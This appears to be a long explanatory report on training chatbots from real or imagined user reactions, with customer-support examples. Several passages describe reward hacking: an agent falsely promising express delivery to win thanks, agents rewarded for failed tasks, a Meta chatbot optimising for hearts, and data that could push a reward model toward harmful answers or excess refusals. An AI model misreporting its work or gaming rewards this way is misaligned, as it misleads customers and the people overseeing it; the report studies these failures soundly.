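The subtraction probably helps because many features of a reply make every stock reaction less likely, whether kind or unkind. If reply A also asked for the customer's phone number, the customer would most likely answer with the number, so all six of A's log probabilities might fall by 3. On positive phrases alone, A would then average −19 and lose to B, which averages −18. A's full score wouldn't change, because the subtraction cancels the drop.

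The three categories matter much less. Removing either the engagingness or the instruction-following phrases lowers accuracy by about two points, and removing the understanding phrases lowers it by only 0.17 points.

But according to the appendix of the preprint *Aligning Language Models Using Follow-up Likelihood as Reward Signal* (2024), the probability of a single negative phrase, "What are you trying to say?", picks the better reply in 66.6 per cent of pairs, slightly more than all sixty phrases together. On the rating sets it does worse than the full method, with an absolute correlation of 0.317 against 0.433. It was also selected as the best of many phrases on the same benchmarks, so some of its success may be luck. Still, if one question can match the whole set at picking the better reply, many of the other phrases must add very little to that task.

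*Unsupervised Evaluation of Interactive Dialog with DialoGPT* (Mehri and Eskenazi, 2020) introduced the idea of scoring a reply by imagined reactions, but used it to grade finished chatbots rather than train them. It measured how likely each reaction was under DialoGPT, a model trained on Reddit conversations. It then subtracted the total for negative reactions from the total for positive ones, where Follow-up Likelihood as Reward uses averages. The overall correlation with human ratings was 0.209 for single replies and 0.443 for whole conversations. Mehri and Eskenazi expected complaints to be more informative than praise, because people may well object that a reply is irrelevant but hardly ever congratulate a speaker on being relevant.

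De Bruyn, Lotfi and colleagues (2022), in *Open-Domain Dialog Evaluation using Follow-Ups Likelihood*, tested this phrase by phrase. Negative phrases had an average correlation of 0.39 with human ratings, and positive ones 0.24. They kept five phrases, all negative, including "What are you trying to say?", and reached correlations of 0.51 for single replies and 0.69 for whole conversations. They chose the five on the same 124 conversations they used for the final test, which inflates the result. Zhang and colleagues' negative-only scorer did badly, but it used thirty phrases without this screening, so the two findings are compatible. A few well-chosen negative phrases may be enough, whereas a long unscreened list seems to need positive ones too.

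### Modest gains for the chatbot

To test the method in training, Zhang and colleagues drew 100,000 prompts from Nectar, a public collection. Llama 3 wrote the replies and scored them in the role of an imagined user. They then trained it on the resulting pairs with DPO. Its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general instructions, rose from 28.72 to 33.17 per cent. On WildBench, another test, the trained model beat the original 57.57 per cent of the time.

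Other results were weaker. The average rating on a third test, FLASK, fell from 3.76 to 3.72 out of 5. Qwen2's AlpacaEval score fell from 29.74 to 28.78 after training on pairs it had scored itself. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the Llama experiment with prompts from UltraFeedback, training on FLR pairs gave 32.60 per cent on AlpacaEval, compared with 41.40 per cent for ArmoRM pairs. So a good trained reward model scores replies much better where it fits the task. Language models judged all these tests, and the study did not measure which chatbot people preferred.

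### Tuning the imagined user

The scorer improves if the stand-in first learns how dissatisfied and satisfied users talk. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-3.5-Turbo rewrite 100,000 critiques from UltraFeedback as first-person remarks that a user might make to the chatbot. They then fine-tuned the stand-in to produce each remark after the reply it was about. The method uses these remarks only for training, and it still scores replies with the sixty stock phrases, without generating any text.

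Tuning raised accuracy on the labelled pairs from 66.44 to 71.02 per cent with Llama 3 and from 63.59 to 69.98 with Qwen2. Llama's average correlation with ratings reached 0.577, higher than ArmoRM's. On a set of hard chat comparisons, however, tuned Llama dropped from 63.16 to 55.92 per cent, while tuned Qwen2 rose from 55.26 to 69.30. With pairs from the tuned Llama scorer, Qwen2's AlpacaEval result rose to 34.26 instead of falling, and Llama's gained only one more point, to 34.22.

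The tuned version lacks what made FLR attractive to a firm with no data, because it depends on a public dataset, critiques written by GPT-4, and a second OpenAI model for the rewriting. No one labels pairs, but GPT-4's critiques still affect which answers the scorer rates highly, and OpenAI's terms may apply to the scorer.

### Phrases for a support desk

Zhang and colleagues didn't test customer support, and their phrases fit it poorly because a customer with a late parcel isn't looking for an interesting reply. It would make sense for a support team to replace the engagingness category with one about whether the reply solved the problem. Its positive phrases could include "That fixed it, thanks" and "Great, that's all I needed", and its negative phrases could include "I've already tried that" and "That doesn't answer my question".

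Domain phrases may suit only some stages of a conversation. Suppose a customer's internet connection is down, and one reply suggests restarting the router while another asks which lights are on. "That fixed it" could follow the first reply but would make no sense after the second, so the score would favour guessing over diagnosis, even if a good technician would ask about the lights. The phrase list needs some reactions that suit a good question, perhaps "Sure, let me check", and the team should check how the list scores first replies and last replies separately.

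Choosing phrases by intuition is risky because some worked much better than others. A team could have its own agents compare a few hundred pairs of replies, then use half of the pairs to choose phrases and the other half to test them. With 300 test pairs, an accuracy of 66 per cent has a standard error of about 2.7 points, so the test can't settle small differences between phrases.

The underlying model needs the same check. Zhang and colleagues had FLR rank thirty chatbots and compared the ranking with votes from real users of Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots. The correlation was 0.897 with Llama 3 as the underlying model but only 0.631 with Qwen2, which is similar in size and age. I see no way to predict without testing which model will simulate a customer well.

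### A plausible reaction and a real one

The imagined customer knows only what is in the conversation. In the late-parcel example, a third reply, C, might be, "I've upgraded you to express delivery and it will arrive tomorrow morning." If nobody has upgraded anything, C is the worst of the three replies. But the stand-in can't check the order system, so thanks would seem very likely after C, and C would probably outscore the honest reply A. A real customer would also be pleased at first, but would write again when no parcel came. Mehri and Eskenazi warned in 2020 that a model could earn high scores by producing replies that invite particular reactions. That danger was small when the scores only graded finished chatbots, but it is larger now that they are used to select training data.

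There is also some doubt about whether instruction-tuned models can imitate customers. According to *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), a growing body of research finds them too predictable and cooperative to represent human users well. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) measured the mismatch on conversations between the public and ChatGPT. They used perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among at each step. On real users' messages, an instruction-tuned Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters had a perplexity of 17.48, while a version trained on such messages had 4.05. The instruction-tuned model with 27 billion parameters did only slightly better than the smaller one, at 15.26.

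The same conversations contain few of the reactions that FLR uses to score replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro classified 238,636 user turns and found criticism in 14.15 per cent and praise in 1.26 per cent. Most users went on to their next request. A low base rate doesn't bias the comparison between two replies, because it affects both equally, but it means that a model has seen few real examples of the praise it is supposed to predict. Support customers probably say thank you more often than ChatGPT users do.

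A firm with transcripts could train the model that stands in for the user on its own customers' messages, as *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) does with public chatbot conversations. This would replace UltraFeedback and GPT-3.5-Turbo with private data. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) argues for training such a model to maximize the probability of what people actually said next, because rewards from a judge model can lead to reward hacking.

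Naous and colleagues trained a simulated user to give a private rating from 1 to 5 before writing each message. On 909 conversations about mathematics and document writing, the 4-billion-parameter model's ratings correlated at 0.38 with the human participants' ratings, compared with 0.24 for the instruction-tuned model. But the better imitation made little difference to a small assistant trained on the ratings. The assistant met 28.8 per cent of the requirements on a test before training, 40.5 per cent after training with the ordinary simulated user and 41.4 per cent with the more realistic one.

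### Reactions checked against results

The successor closest to customer support keeps the imagined reaction but adds a check on the facts. Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction*, train service agents that can look up and change records in a simulated company. DeepSeek-V4-Flash plays the customer and labels each of its own messages with a strategy that the agent can't see. Confirming something, closing the conversation or supplying requested information counts as +1 for the agent's preceding turn. Asking for clarification, challenging the solution or changing one's mind counts as −1. The method compares these values across several attempts at the same task and adds them to a reward for the final state of the database:

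$$A = A_{\text{outcome}} + \lambda A_{\text{reaction}}.$$

Zhao and colleagues cap λ at 0.5 so that the outcome carries the most weight. An agent that falsely promises express delivery might please the simulated customer, but it would lose credit because the database is unchanged. The agent that correctly refuses a refund on day 31 loses credit when the customer objects but earns it back at the end.

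Compared with training on outcomes alone, the average success rate across nine sets of service tasks rose from 34.7 to 40.6 per cent for an 8-billion-parameter agent and from 42.5 to 52.7 per cent for a 14-billion-parameter one. Much of the gain came from telecoms tasks. The larger agent's success rate rose from 26.3 to 83.6 per cent on one telecoms set but fell from 69.0 to 62.3 per cent on a retail set. Assigning the plus and minus signs at random removed the smaller agent's gain in telecoms, which suggests that the content of the reactions mattered there.

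Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, dispense with both the stock phrases and the imagined user. FLR measures how probable a reaction is after a reply. They turn this around and measure how the probability of each token in the reply changes once the model has read the user's real next message, *o*:

$$A_i = \log P(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i}) - \log P(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}).$$

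In one example, a user wants a yes or no and gets a full sentence. After the complaint "I said YES or NO only", the model gives the extra words a lower probability, and training discourages them. Training on about 14,000 public conversations raised Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 46.1 per cent and Qwen3-8B's from 49.3 to 51.9 per cent, though Qwen3-4B lost 1.2 points on a test of hard prompts. Nobody has to decide beforehand which phrases count as praise, but a firm can use this method only after its customers have started writing back.

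## WildReward, which learns from what users say next

A user who writes "You didn't answer my question" implicitly rates the chatbot's last reply. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on about 186,000 such reactions. Unlike Follow-up Likelihood as Reward, which relies on hypothetical user responses, WildReward learns from messages that users sent during ordinary chats, so nobody had to click on an emoji or a thumbs-up.

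The messages come from WildChat, a public dataset of conversations with ChatGPT. WildChat has no preference labels, so the method avoids public preference data but still relies on a public dataset. In principle, a firm could run the same procedure on its own transcripts, but Peng and colleagues didn't try it on customer support.

### Sorting the follow-up messages

Most follow-up messages contain no feedback on the previous reply. Peng and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to classify a sample of 10,000. It labelled about 82 per cent as neutral, 17 per cent as negative and only 1 per cent as positive. The researchers read 200 of the messages by hand and found that about 86 per cent of the neutral ones were new requests unrelated to the previous reply.

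For the full dataset, the model sorted messages into five levels of satisfaction. These examples come from its instructions.

| Level | Example | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit rejection | "You didn't answer my question." | 1 |
| Error correction | "I asked for Python, not C++." | 2 |
| Neutral or unclear | "Okay, next question." | none |
| Positive engagement | "That's helpful — can we apply it to drones?" | 3 |
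| Explicit satisfaction | "Thanks, this solves it." | 4 |

Peng and colleagues then relabeled a neutral message as positive if it closely resembled a message with positive feedback no more than two turns away. This recovered about 12,310 items. They had checked the idea on only 20 cases, 18 of which supported it. They also used gpt-oss-120b to look for users who had complained about a justified refusal, and corrected 572 labels. Then they dropped the remaining neutral messages.

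On support conversations, this kind of label should avoid some of Sentimatic's mistakes. A model that classifies the user's opinion of the reply would probably label "Fine, but I still have no parcel" as a complaint, whereas Sentimatic counts it in the agent's favour. It would probably label "Oh, that's a shame", a customer's response to a correct refusal, as neutral, so the message would drop out of the data.

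However, some labels may reflect a judge model's assessment of the chatbot's reply rather than the user's reaction. According to the instructions in the paper's appendix, when a user's message is unclear, the model can evaluate the reply itself, marking a very good one as positive engagement and a poor one as a rejection.

The paper doesn't report how many labels arose this way, but there may be many. In the first sample, only about one in eighteen messages with a verdict was positive. In the full dataset, almost a quarter of the labelled items were positive even before the 12,310 recovered items were added. Those items increased the positive group by 29 per cent, so it must have had roughly 42,000 items before. The most likely reason for the higher share is that the instructions for the full dataset let the model judge the reply. The first sample's instructions didn't, though they defined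 positive feedback in much the same way.

### One label per reply

A Bradley-Terry reward model is trained on pairs of replies to the same message, but transcripts contain only one reply to each message. Peng and colleagues instead train on single replies, each labeled from 1 to 4.

They use ordinal regression, a method for labels that have an order but no fixed distance between them. For a conversation *x* and a reply *y*, the model estimates three probabilities: that the label ℓ is above 1, above 2 and above 3. Write

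$$p_k = P(\ell > k \mid x, y), \qquad k = 1, 2, 3.$$

The loss treats each one as a separate yes-or-no question:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{k=1}^{3}\Big[\mathbb{1}(\ell > k)\log p_k + \big(1-\mathbb{1}(\ell > k)\big)\log(1-p_k)\Big].$$

The symbol 𝟙 is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't. The score is

$$r(x,y) = 1 + p_1 + p_2 + p_3.$$

Suppose the model assigns probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 that a reply about a late parcel has a label above 1, 2 and 3 respectively. The reply's score is 1 + 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.1 = 2.6. This equals the expected label, because the probabilities imply a 10 per cent chance of label 1, 30 per cent of label 2, 50 per cent of label 3 and 10 per cent of label 4.

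If the customer then writes "That's helpful, which depot is it at?", the label is 3. The right answers to the three questions are yes, yes and no, and the loss is −log 0.9 − log 0.6 − log 0.9, or about 0.72. If the customer instead writes "You didn't answer my question", the label is 1 and the loss is about 3.3. The loss is therefore larger when a guess is off by two levels than when it is off by one, which wouldn't be true if the model treated the four labels as unrelated categories.

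The scores are meant to be comparable between conversations, unlike Bradley-Terry scores. A firm could then set one threshold, say 2.0, and send any reply below it to a human agent. To test whether the scores are comparable, Peng and colleagues took replies to different messages and checked whether those that pleased users scored higher than those that annoyed them. WildReward did much better than conventional reward models on the 948 test items. But the test labels came from nearly the same procedure as its training data, which gave it a considerable advantage.

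The request is also a confounder when comparing different conversations. Some requests draw complaints whatever the chatbot answers, because they are hard or the person is already angry, so the reward model can learn to predict a low label from the request alone. This does little harm when the model compares two replies to the same message, since it lowers both scores similarly, but it could distort a threshold applied to every conversation.

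WildReward doesn't need preference pairs for its own training, but it can produce them for training a chatbot. The policy model writes several replies to one message, WildReward scores them, and, as in Follow-up Likelihood as Reward, the highest- and lowest-scoring replies form the pair.

### Benchmarks and chatbot training

Peng and colleagues trained two versions of WildReward from Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and compared them with eight reward models trained on preference pairs. The table gives the percentage of correct choices for three of the eight.

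| Reward model | RewardBench | RM-Bench, hard | PPE Human | PPE Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildReward 4B | 83.6 | 68.6 | 61.6 | 63.6 |
| WildReward 8B | 86.0 | 69.7 | 62.5 | 65.6 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 90.4 | 55.8 | 60.6 | 60.6 |
| Athene-RM 8B | 84.8 | 51.4 | 64.6 | 62.0 |
| INF-ORM 70B | 95.1 | 54.0 | 64.2 | 64.4 |

The 8-billion-parameter version of WildReward beat only one of the eight comparison models on RewardBench. On PPE Human, which tests agreement with people's preferences, it scored 62.5 per cent, and the others scored between 59.2 and 64.6. So WildReward predicts human preferences about as well as the models trained on preference pairs, though none of them predicts those preferences well.

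WildReward was clearly better than the rival models on the hard part of RM-Bench, where the wrong answer has the more attractive style. Peng and colleagues suggest that real users complain about long answers that are wrong, whereas annotators may be impressed by their length. That is plausible, but most of the rival models started from older Llama or Gemma models. A Qwen3 model trained on ordinary preference pairs would have shown how much of the advantage came from the users' messages.

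The gap between two WildReward scores is a good guide to how reliable the comparison is. When Peng and colleagues converted the gaps into probabilities, the predicted probabilities differed from the actual accuracy by 2.76 percentage points on average, compared with 8.81 for ArmoRM. When they kept only pairs with a gap of at least 0.2, accuracy rose from about 78 to 87 per cent, and about half of the pairs remained. Anyone who uses the scores to build training data can apply this filter with little effort.

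They then used WildReward to train Llama 3.1 8B on 20,000 prompts from a public instruction set. In offline DPO, the chatbot wrote four replies per prompt before training began, and the pairs made from them stayed fixed. In online DPO, the current version of the chatbot wrote eight new replies per prompt during training. The last column shows the average score on six tests, which also cover mathematics and general knowledge.

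| Training | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.1 | 55.7 | 58.1 |
| Offline DPO with WildReward | 33.8 | 55.4 | 58.6 |
| Online DPO with ArmoRM | 37.9 | 57.7 | 60.4 |
| Online DPO with WildReward | 41.3 | 63.5 | 62.6 |

The offline version hardly helped. Peng and colleagues think the fixed replies soon stopped resembling what the chatbot would write. Online training also had twice as many replies to choose from, so the best and worst replies differed more. This makes WildReward less convenient for a company, because the scorer has to run throughout training. GPT-4o mini judged the replies on AlpacaEval and Arena Hard, and the researchers did not ask people which chatbot they preferred.

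Peng and colleagues also compared datasets of equal size, one drawn from ten times as many users as the other. The one with more users always produced a better reward model. Support logs should be good in this respect, since they typically contain a few messages from each of many customers.

### Complaints about correct refusals

Users sometimes complain when the chatbot is right, such as when it refuses to help with a crime. Without a correction, the reward model learns from these complaints that refusing is a mistake.

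The 572 corrected labels make up only 0.3 per cent of the data, but they had a large effect. Peng and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter model with and without its two repairs and tested it on pairs where one reply is helpful and the other is a refusal. The table shows the percentage of pairs it judged correctly.

| Training data | Harmful request, refusal is right | Harmless request, help is right |
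|---|---|---|
| Complete | 90.4 | 72.0 |
| Without the corrected refusals | 28.5 | 97.0 |
| Without the recovered neutral messages | 68.3 | 77.5 |

At 28.5 per cent accuracy, the model preferred the harmful answer in most cases. Correct refusals are probably so rare in the data, and so often followed by a complaint, that a few hundred labels can determine how the model scores all of them. The correction also made the model much worse on harmless requests, where accuracy fell from 97.0 to 72.0 per cent, though the paper presents it as a clear improvement. A chatbot trained with the corrected model might refuse too often.

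Customer support involves far more refusals than general chat, and most have nothing to do with safety. An agent may have to refuse a refund requested a day after the 30-day window closed, or decline to waive a fee. If the customer replies "That's ridiculous, I want my money back", the pipeline would label the agent's correct answer as rejected.

The published correction wouldn't catch this. Its instructions are to check whether the user's request was harmful or sensitive, and to treat any refusal of a harmless request as the chatbot's error. Asking for a late refund is harmless, so refusing one would count as an error. A support team would have to replace the safety check with a check against its own rules, and give the model those rules. The team would also need to test the new check on customers who should get a refund as well as customers who shouldn't.

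### Complaints that say what was missing

WildReward reduces each message to a number, but a complaint often explains how to fix the reply. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses this information to write the better reply as well. GPT-4 searched 148,715 WildChat conversations for signs of satisfaction and dissatisfaction and found them in about 12.8 per cent. Its labels matched those of human annotators fairly well for satisfaction but only moderately for dissatisfaction (a kappa of 0.69 and 0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

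The reply that provoked the complaint becomes the rejected one. GPT-4 then summarises what the user wanted, for example shorter and more direct answers, and writes a new reply with that summary in its instructions, which becomes the chosen reply. If a customer answers the apology for a late order with "I don't need an apology, I need the tracking number", the new reply should contain the number. As with RM-Distiller's rewrites, GPT-4 would have to make up the number unless it could see the order.

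The main dataset has 20,281 pairs. Training on them raised the length-corrected AlpacaEval score of Phi 3, a small Microsoft model, from 24.3 to 34.9 per cent, compared with 32.5 per cent after training on a similar number of pairs from UltraFeedback prompts. Qwen 2 scored higher with UltraFeedback (40.6 per cent) than with GPT-4's WildFeedback replies (39.4 per cent), although Shi and colleagues say that their data was consistently better.

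GPT-4 may simply write better replies than the older models that produced many of the originals. In that case, a chatbot trained on the pairs could learn to imitate GPT-4 without learning much about what users want. Testing this requires a control in which the same model answers the same message again without seeing the complaint.

*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) included this control. Its method, RLHI, has Llama 3.1 8B revise its own reply using the user's follow-up, then trains the model on the revised and original replies with DPO. It also gives the model a summary of the user's preferences from past conversations. In a test on held-out WildChat users, OpenAI's o3 preferred the trained model's replies to ChatGPT's original ones 52.0 per cent of the time. The control reached 46.3 per cent and the untrained model 32.5, so more than two thirds of the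 gain came without the follow-up messages. On AlpacaEval, the two kinds of training scored almost the same, at 35.2 and 34.7 per cent.

Unlike Peng and colleagues, Jin and colleagues also used human judges. Ten participants each judged 50 replies and preferred the RLHI model to the untrained Llama 72.6 per cent of the time. The participants didn't compare it with the control, so their votes confirm that the training helped but not that the users' messages were the reason.

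RLHI also depends on a reward model that someone else has trained. Jin and colleagues used Athene-RM-8B to discard revisions that scored below the original, along with other low-quality pairs. The score on the WildChat test rose by 23.4 points with this filter and by 2.5 without it. A second version of RLHI, for requests without follow-up, relies on Athene-RM-8B even more. The reward model picks the replies that best and least suit the user's past preferences from a set of 64, and people preferred the resulting model to the untrained one 74.0 per cent of the time. A firm without preference data would therefore still be relying on the preferences used to train Athene-RM-8B, and could pass any faults in that model on to its own.

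Kleine Buening and colleagues need no filter or sorting step. If a user asks for an email and then asks for 27 times 4, the second message hardly changes the probability of any word in the email, so the model learns almost nothing from it. When they trained Qwen3-8B on a random sample of WildChat, its AlpacaEval score rose by 1.4 points, about half as much as with the selected WildFeedback conversations, but its score on hard prompts fell from 14.0 to 13.4. They warn that the method can't distinguish a fair complaint from an attempt to push the model into bad behaviour, so it would also learn from the customer who objects to a correct refusal.

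### How noisy the messages are

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), who studied WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, are much more sceptical about training on such messages. Their first doubt is whether the feedback can be identified reliably. They labelled every follow-up in 109 conversations by hand and compared the results with GPT-4o mini's. Only 61 per cent of the messages that the model marked as feedback really were, and it found only 36 per cent of the actual feedback.

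GPT-4o mini is a small, old model, and gpt-oss-120b may well do better. Peng and colleagues describe its accuracy as high and report little noise in 100 finished items, but they don't give an error rate. Definitions of feedback also vary. In WildChat, gpt-oss-120b found feedback in 18 per cent of follow-ups, while GPT-4o, using Jin and colleagues' broader definition, found it in about 38 per cent.

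Liu and colleagues found that prompts followed by praise were slightly more toxic than average, because some users thank a chatbot for answering a request it should have refused. In one example, a user praises the chatbot for breaking its safety rules. WildReward corrects for complaints about justified refusals, but its paper describes no similar check for praise of harmful answers.

Liu and colleagues' main experiment tested whether the content of a complaint helps. They had GPT-4o mini write new replies to messages whose original reply had drawn a complaint, sometimes giving it the complaint and sometimes having it write from scratch. They then used SFT to train two 7-billion-parameter models on 20,000 new replies of each kind. The table shows the results with WildChat data. MT-Bench has short questions written by people, and WildBench has longer, harder ones from real users.

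| Training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Random messages, answered from scratch | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Messages with complaints, answered from scratch | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Messages with complaints, answered with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |
| KTO on praise and complaints | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |

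Seeing the complaint improved results on the short questions but made them much worse on the hard ones. Mistral's WildBench score was 20 points lower than with answers written from scratch. Even choosing messages that had drawn complaints gave no better WildBench results than choosing messages at random.

Liu and colleagues suggest that hard questions already state clearly what the user wants, so a model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes follows those questions less closely. A later paper illustrates this with a user who asks for a pasta recipe, gets one, and then says that it should be vegan. Training pairs the improved reply, a vegan recipe, with the original request, so the model learns to give vegan recipes to people who only asked for pasta. The pairs in WildFeedback carry the same risk.

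WildReward is less prone to this mistake because it never trains on the rewritten recipe, but it still gives the original recipe a low label, although nothing was wrong with it. The closest comparison in the table is KTO, which trains the chatbot directly on single replies marked good or bad. KTO improved Mistral but lowered Vicuna's WildBench score. WildReward uses similar labels with more success, perhaps because a reward model averages over many users before it influences the chatbot. This is only a guess, since the models and tests also differ.

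Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) give the pasta example in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, a direct reply to Liu and colleagues. They argue that the feedback is useful but that judge models fail to detect this. On 1,000 real complaints, Gemini 3 Flash fixed the problem 89 per cent of the time when it saw the complaint and 70 per cent when it didn't. For the smaller Qwen3-8B, the figures were 53 and 26 per cent. The researchers then had a stronger Gemini model judge the cases in which only the reply written with the complaint had fixed the problem. It preferred that reply in just 34 per cent of Gemini 3 Flash's cases and 54 per cent of Qwen's.

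This is a fair objection to one of Liu and colleagues' results. On LMSYS data, a reward model scored the new reply written with the complaint above the one written without it only 19 per cent of the time, or 48 per cent when the model was also given the complaint. The reward model may well have missed real improvements. The objection is weaker against the training results, because the damage on WildBench appeared on new questions where nobody had complained. Don-Yehiya and colleagues didn't train any models, and they used a language model to decide whether each problem was fixed. On the real complaints, its decisions agreed poorly with those of human annotators (a kappa of 0.24).

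They had also removed more than half of the feedback beforehand. Gemini 3 Flash judged that only 47.9 per cent of it would apply to everyone who asked the same question, and the rest was personal taste, like the wish for a vegan recipe. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, found something similar in WildReward's own training data. They split the messages into separate points and classified them with Qwen3-8B. About 19 per cent named something that any good answer needed, 43 per cent were optional refinements, and 38 per cent gave no usable direction. Many low labels therefore probably went to replies that would have suited someone else. These shares are not labelling error rates, however, because a message like "Perfect answer" suggests no change but is still a valid sign of satisfaction.

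For a support team, this means separating complaints about the answer from complaints about the customer's own taste or situation. "You gave me the returns address for the wrong country" points to an error if the customer had already named the country, and to missing information if they hadn't. The complaint should count against the reply only if the customer had named the country.

### Thanks for a task that failed

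A ChatGPT user can usually check a reply at once by running the code or reading the poem, but support customers often can't tell whether the agent has done what they asked. If an agent falsely promises express delivery and the customer writes "Perfect, thank you!", the agent's reply would get a label of 4.

Kongsilp (2026) provides the best available evidence on this problem in *Learning through Discernment*. Kongsilp trained small agents every night on the day's attempts that users seemed to approve of, using a separate 0.6-billion-parameter model to classify users' reactions. The classifier's first version, trained mainly on WildReward's labels, correctly distinguished approval from disapproval in 94 per cent of held-out WildChat messages. But it also classified "Thank you so much for trying! I'll look on my own" as full praise, with more than 90 per cent confidence. Kongsilp attributes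 this error to a shortage of examples in which users respond politely to failure. The classifier also had no access to the agent's reply, whereas gpt-oss-120b did when it produced the labels, so WildReward itself may handle such messages better.

A few mistakes of this kind can ruin an agent. The second version of the reader used labels from a different model but still classified some polite goodbyes as successes. In a simulated shop, three of five agents stopped buying anything after the first night, when each had learned from between one and three failed attempts that ended in thanks. The third version first checks whether the message contains a clear verdict. It wrongly classified 1.0 per cent of polite complaints and goodbyes as successes, compared with 15.8 per cent for the second.

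Interpreting users' messages more accurately didn't help in customer service. Kongsilp tested the third version on τ²-bench, where an agent changes bookings and orders for a simulated customer who can't see the company's database. The reader interpreted the customers' messages correctly, but 80 per cent of the attempts it approved had failed. The customers had thanked the agent because they believed it had succeeded.

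The figure would be lower for a competent agent. Kongsilp's agents were tiny models with at most 1.7 billion parameters. If customers thank an agent equally often whether or not it has succeeded, the share of failures among the thanked attempts equals the agent's overall failure rate. For an agent that fails one task in ten, about one in ten thanked attempts would be a failure.

A model can't learn to spot these cases from WildReward's public data, because Peng and colleagues removed conversations that needed outside tools or documents. Many support replies depend on an order record or a company rule. A firm applying the method to its own logs could check each expression of thanks against the database before using it as a label. It would also have to decide what to do with the last reply in each conversation, which WildReward doesn't label either.

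## Emoji reactions at Meta and thumbs-up ratings at OpenAI

A customer can rate a reply by tapping a heart or a thumbs-up under it. Developers don't have to wait for a business outcome, and they don't need a language model to interpret the tap, whereas WildReward uses one to interpret written follow-ups. A tap can also label the last reply in a conversation, which has no follow-up. But hardly anyone taps, and the people who do are not typical. Meta and OpenAI have both trained chatbots on such reactions, and both chatbots learned to please users in ways their developers had not wanted.

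### Why Meta chose hearts

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Meta AI, Meta's general chatbot, to earn more heart reactions, which users leave by holding a finger on a reply and picking the heart. The researchers wanted a signal that was common enough to train on, clearly positive or negative, and linked to long-term satisfaction.

To check the last point, they tested whether reactions on a new user's first day predicted whether the user was still active 8 to 14 days later. They controlled for how much the user had used the chatbot on the first day, including to make images. For every ten-point rise in the percentage of replies with a given reaction, the odds of still being active were 8% higher for hearts, 5% higher for thumbs-up and 7% lower for thumbs-down.

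Suppose 40 per cent of new users normally stay. The odds of staying are 0.4 divided by 0.6, or 0.67, and multiplying by 1.08 raises them to 0.72, or 41.9 per cent of users. The link is modest, and ten points is an enormous increase when only about 0.1 per cent of all replies get a heart. It may not be causal either, because someone who already enjoys chatting with an AI will probably both leave hearts and come back. Retention would also be an odd target for a support desk, since a customer whose router works again has no reason to return.

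### A classifier for a one-in-a-thousand event

The training set had a million replies, each labelled 1 if it received a heart and 0 if it didn't, along with up to ten preceding turns of conversation. Random sampling would have yielded only about 1,000 replies with hearts, so Han and colleagues raised the share to 10 per cent, or 100,000. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to estimate the probability of a heart. The loss is the same as WildReward's, but with one yes-or-no question instead of three.

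Extra positive examples give the model more to learn from, but they also multiply its estimated odds of a heart by about 111. An estimate of 10 per cent therefore corresponds to a real chance of about 0.1 per cent, and an estimate of 20 per cent to about 0.22 per cent. The order of the scores stays the same, and training a chatbot requires only that order.

A support firm would struggle to gather this much data. At one heart per thousand replies, collecting 100,000 hearts would take about 100 million replies. A firm that sends 50,000 replies a month would need more than 160 years.

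On new conversations, the model scored a reply that had received a heart above one that hadn't in 85 per cent of random comparisons. This figure overstates how well the model judges replies, because the two replies usually come from different conversations. Hearts are more common in companionship, recommendations and personal writing, so the model, like WildReward, can do well just by identifying the kind of conversation.

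Han and colleagues tested whether single labels can teach a model to compare replies to the same message. From each pair in a public preference dataset, they discarded one reply at random and labelled the other as good or bad. A reward model trained on the remaining replies was only about 3 per cent less accurate than one trained on the full pairs. This result is encouraging for firms that have only one reply per conversation. But every reply in the test had a label from someone who had compared it with an alternative, whereas 999 out of 1,000 verdicts from Meta AI users are missing.

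A chatbot's average score predicted heart reactions very well. Han and colleagues had ten versions of the chatbot answer the same 10,000 prompts and compared each version's average score with the change in how often real users gave it hearts. The correlation was 0.95. With only ten versions, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.80 to 0.99, but even the low end is high. None of the ten had been trained to raise the score, so the result doesn't show that the score stays reliable once a chatbot is trained to raise it.

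### More hearts and more goodbyes

Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 chatbot, giving the heart score a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In a live test, each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the heart score | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in live heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
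| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe replies to hostile prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

A 28 per cent rise means 1,280 hearts per million replies instead of 1,000. The gain for the moderate version is less certain. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.7 to 19 per cent, and the calculation treats every prompt as independent, although one user can leave several hearts.

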